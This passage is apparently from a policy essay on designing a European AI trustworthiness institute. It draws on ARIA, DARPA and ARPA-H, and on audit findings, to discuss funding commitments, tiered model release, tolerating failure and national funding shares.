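Public bodies also tend to report what is easy to count. ARIA aimed to open first calls for seven new programmes in 2025–26 and opened eight. It also notes that 96% of quarterly reports received a response within 30 working days. Those are reasonable targets for managers, but an agency could meet them with a poor choice of programmes.

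### Long commitments in a fast-moving field

Researchers will not leave secure jobs for a programme that may close within a year, but a plan made in 2026 may be obsolete by 2029. The blueprint's programmes last five to seven years, while its €30–35 billion in funding covers three and AI chips last about four on average, so a programme could run longer than both its funding and its chips.

The institute can commit to different things for different lengths of time. It could buy chips in stages and promise researchers a job for the full term, as long as they accept a move if their programme ends. Petropoulos and colleagues note that CERN's members commit to paying for at least seven years. A commitment of that length would cover one full round of programmes. The plan for each programme should be easier to change than any of these commitments.

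Short projects can show when a plan needs changing. ARIA is funding 12 nine-month projects on whether AI systems can form hypotheses, run experiments in automated laboratories and decide what to do next. The projects are meant to show both what such systems can do and how they fail. A trustworthiness institute could run similar tests each year on the tasks its programmes pay people to do, and shrink a programme when ordinary AI tools can do those tasks as well as people.

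### Openness and misuse

Open results let outsiders check the institute's work and let small companies build on it, but they also reach people who want to do harm. Petropoulos and colleagues propose that the institute publish its models at first, license them to vetted companies as they become more dangerous, and keep the most dangerous ones on its own machines and sell access to them.

That is a sensible order, but it gives the institute a financial interest in secrecy. The authors expect selling access could bring in more than a programme needs. The institute earns nothing from a model that is safe to publish, so leaders short of money might be quick to call a model dangerous. The Scaling and Deployment Board should publish its reasons whenever it advises against releasing a model, and the revenue should go to the common budget instead of the programme that made the model.

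Good security is also expensive. Juijn and colleagues expect attacks by groups with budgets of $1 million to $10 million. Their immediate priority is protection that would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff, which covers only the lower end of that range. Most of the interpretability and architectures projects could stay in the lower tier and avoid this cost. Their placement there should not be permanent, though, because a method for finding hidden faults might also help people hide them better.

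### Safety gains that also speed up AI

People will use a model more if they can rely on it, and a better understanding of how models work can help companies build stronger ones. The blueprint treats these effects largely as advantages. It calls for an institute that could one day advance the most capable systems in the world, and it counts faster adoption of AI as a benefit to Europe. Someone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast would see some of these effects as drawbacks.

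The institute can at least include the harm from speeding up risky development in its calculation, assuming each success causes that harm even when others would have solved the original problem anyway. In the worked example, the foundation model's additional impact disappears if the harm from a success reaches €16 billion, a fifth of its assumed payoff. For verifiable architectures, the threshold is €63 billion, nine tenths of their assumed payoff. The thresholds differ mostly because others are more likely to deliver the foundation model. A success in a crowded area causes the full harm but adds only part of the benefit, since others might have succeeded anyway.

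This favours research that helps people decide whether to trust a model, rather than research that improves the model. The two overlap, because companies can use a good test to improve their models. But a company that trains its model to pass a test must at least address the fault that the test detects.

### Foundational work and quick wins

All three of the foundation model's possible partners fit the budget, but pairing it with hardware would put foundational work below the blueprint's 25% minimum. The best set spends two thirds of the money on foundational work, so the minimum doesn't affect it. The minimum would matter if the member countries grew impatient and asked for more applications.

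Some quick wins come from foundational work. The interpretability programme could publish its 100 test models after the first review, which would help other researchers even if the method had failed. Petropoulos and colleagues also propose a team of "systems engineers", technically trained staff who look for practical uses of the institute's research and coordinate between programmes. They cite DARPA as spending 7–9% of its research money on this work in 2017. The same share of €3 billion would be €210–270 million, less than the cost of any one programme in the example.

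An applied programme chosen mainly to keep governments happy can still be justified if it protects the other programmes, as the calculation with two safer programmes showed. The leadership should then be open about why it chose the programme and not present it as high-risk, high-payoff research.

### Defending a 90% failure rate

A public body can defend frequent failure much more easily if the law that created it accepts that risk. Under the act that created it, ARIA "may give particular weight" to large potential benefits from research that carries a high risk of failure. ARIA has turned this into a list of risks that it will and will not take. It accepts a high risk that programmes miss their goals, a medium risk to its budget and reputation, and a low risk of fraud, accidents or breaking the law. Its chair, Matt Clifford, calls it good stewardship to stop projects that don't work out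 and redirect their money.

ARIA also spent only £152 million of the £184 million it was allowed in 2025–26, close to the figure of about £150 million it had forecast in January. Many public bodies hurry to spend what is left at the end of the year, for fear of a smaller budget next time. ARIA says it does not try to spend up to the limit, because directors enlarge, change or stop work as results come in. The EU should give a trustworthiness institute the same freedom to underspend, or the €1 billion held back in the worked example would go to a programme that did not deserve it.

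Stopping failing programmes early also makes a 90% failure rate less expensive. Suppose ten programmes have budgets of €1 billion each and nine fail. If reviews stop six of the nine after they have spent a fifth of their budgets, the failures cost €4.2 billion instead of €9 billion. Every year, the institute should report how much it has spent on failed programmes, alongside the chance of success it gave each programme at the start.

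The institute's harder task is to estimate, even if only roughly, what ordinary grants would have achieved with the same money. Grove (2026), in *How will we know if Aria is hitting the right notes?*, asks how ARIA can prove its worth while the UK's main public research funder, UKRI, is cutting and redirecting its own grants. The institute needs this estimate because a scientist who has just lost a grant will not accept that failure is part of the plan.

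Critics can object to a programme's goals as well as its failures. ETC Group, a campaign organisation, attacks ARIA for funding experiments in solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight to alter the climate). It argues that the experiments violate international moratoria. Such critics would still object if the experiments succeeded, so an institute also has to defend its goals. For AI, critics are likely to object to military uses and the power of large companies.

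### What auditors have asked for

Auditors have mostly asked risk-taking agencies for better records rather than fewer failures. GAO's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) examined 150 programmes that DARPA, the best-known agency of this kind, had completed between 2010 and 2014. GAO could not determine how many had led to technology that the armed forces or companies took up, because DARPA, after more than fifty years, still defined and measured this inconsistently.

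GAO then studied ten of the programmes more closely. The two most important reasons for success were that somebody already wanted the technology and that DARPA had a lasting interest in the field. Both were usually apparent when a programme began, so an institute could check for them during the three months of refinement. It should give existing demand less weight for foundational research, because nobody can yet describe the eventual product and so few buyers will want it.

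GAO recommended that DARPA regularly review its plans for getting technology into use, train its programme managers better for this task and publish more technical data. The Department of Defense rejected the last recommendation and accepted the others only in part. According to Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015), a senior official complained that several findings described DARPA inaccurately. GAO later closed all three recommendations as not implemented. DARPA may have been right that extra reviews would distract its managers from research, but the refusal shows that an auditor's recommendations achieve little if nobody can enforce them.

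ARPA-H's version of the rule of additional impact is now law, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, and has been audited. In February 2024, GAO's *Biomedical Research* called on health agencies to cooperate better in dealing with duplicated research. Fierce Biotech's *ARPA-H behind on efforts to prevent duplicative research, GAO says* reports that ARPA-H was already awarding money before it had finished its plan for avoiding duplication. A European institute should have such a plan before its first call. But some duplication is useful because two teams with different methods can check each other, and an auditor who counts all overlap as waste would discourage that.

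British auditors have gone further and asked a funder to be bolder. Government Transformation's *NAO urges UKRI to embrace risk and strengthen strategy* reports that the National Audit Office told UKRI to define how much risk it accepts and find out what prevents bold decisions. UKRI could not evaluate the long-term effects of its grants because its data were too fragmented. In City AM's *UK research fund suffering from Labour’s lack of strategy, watchdog says*, the head of the audit office calls for a culture of "well-managed risk taking" and asks the government to state more clearly what it expects from the spending.

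None of these audits tests whether an agency chose the right programmes. ARIA's internal auditors, for example, checked how it monitors programmes and gave it their highest rating. This is reassuring about its controls, but an agency with good controls can still fund the wrong programmes. ARIA now lists weak selection of programmes and passive management of the portfolio among its three main strategic risks, and it has introduced a yearly review of every programme. In a European institute, the Mission Alignment Board could carry out such a review, provided that it publishes its findings and its members do not choose their own successors.

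### National shares

Petropoulos and colleagues warn that member countries with a say over programme funding might favour projects that help their own industries. A country with chip makers would have a reason to support hardware-based oversight however that programme ranked, and one with a large AI company might prefer a foundation model.

The damage can be considerable even if the choice of programmes stays the same. Suppose three countries each pay €1 billion and each insists on hosting one of the three programmes. If the architectures programme has to go to a country whose best team is half as likely to succeed, the expected additional impact of the whole set falls by a fifth, from €14.9 billion to about €11.8 billion. Dividing the computing power is even worse, because chips in a large training run have to exchange data at high speed. Juijn and colleagues reject spreading the chips across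 all member countries for this reason.

Choosing only by merit would distribute the money very unevenly, though. In 2025–26, 59% of the research money that ARIA awarded went to London and the East of England, 1.9% to Scotland and 1% to the West Midlands. A single country can tolerate this because its taxpayers share one government. A member state that paid 10% of the institute's budget and received 1% of its research money might well leave.

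The blueprint offers a partial solution. Distributed programmes can include teams in many countries, while sensitive work stays at one central site. But this gives the leadership a political reason to choose the distributed form even when an in-house team would do better. The blueprint also recommends the European Space Agency as a model because its council sets strategy and its director general runs the agency. The institute should copy that division of roles, but not the agency's practice of placing contracts in each member country roughly in proportion to what the country pays.

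The institute could instead give every member country equal access to its results, training places and spare computing power, and let its leadership decide where to locate programmes. If the members insist on a financial return, they should measure it over ten years and across all spending, including buildings and data centres, so that no single programme has to go to a particular country. Political representatives would also find it harder to favour their own industries if they set the total budget before they knew which programmes the leadership would choose.
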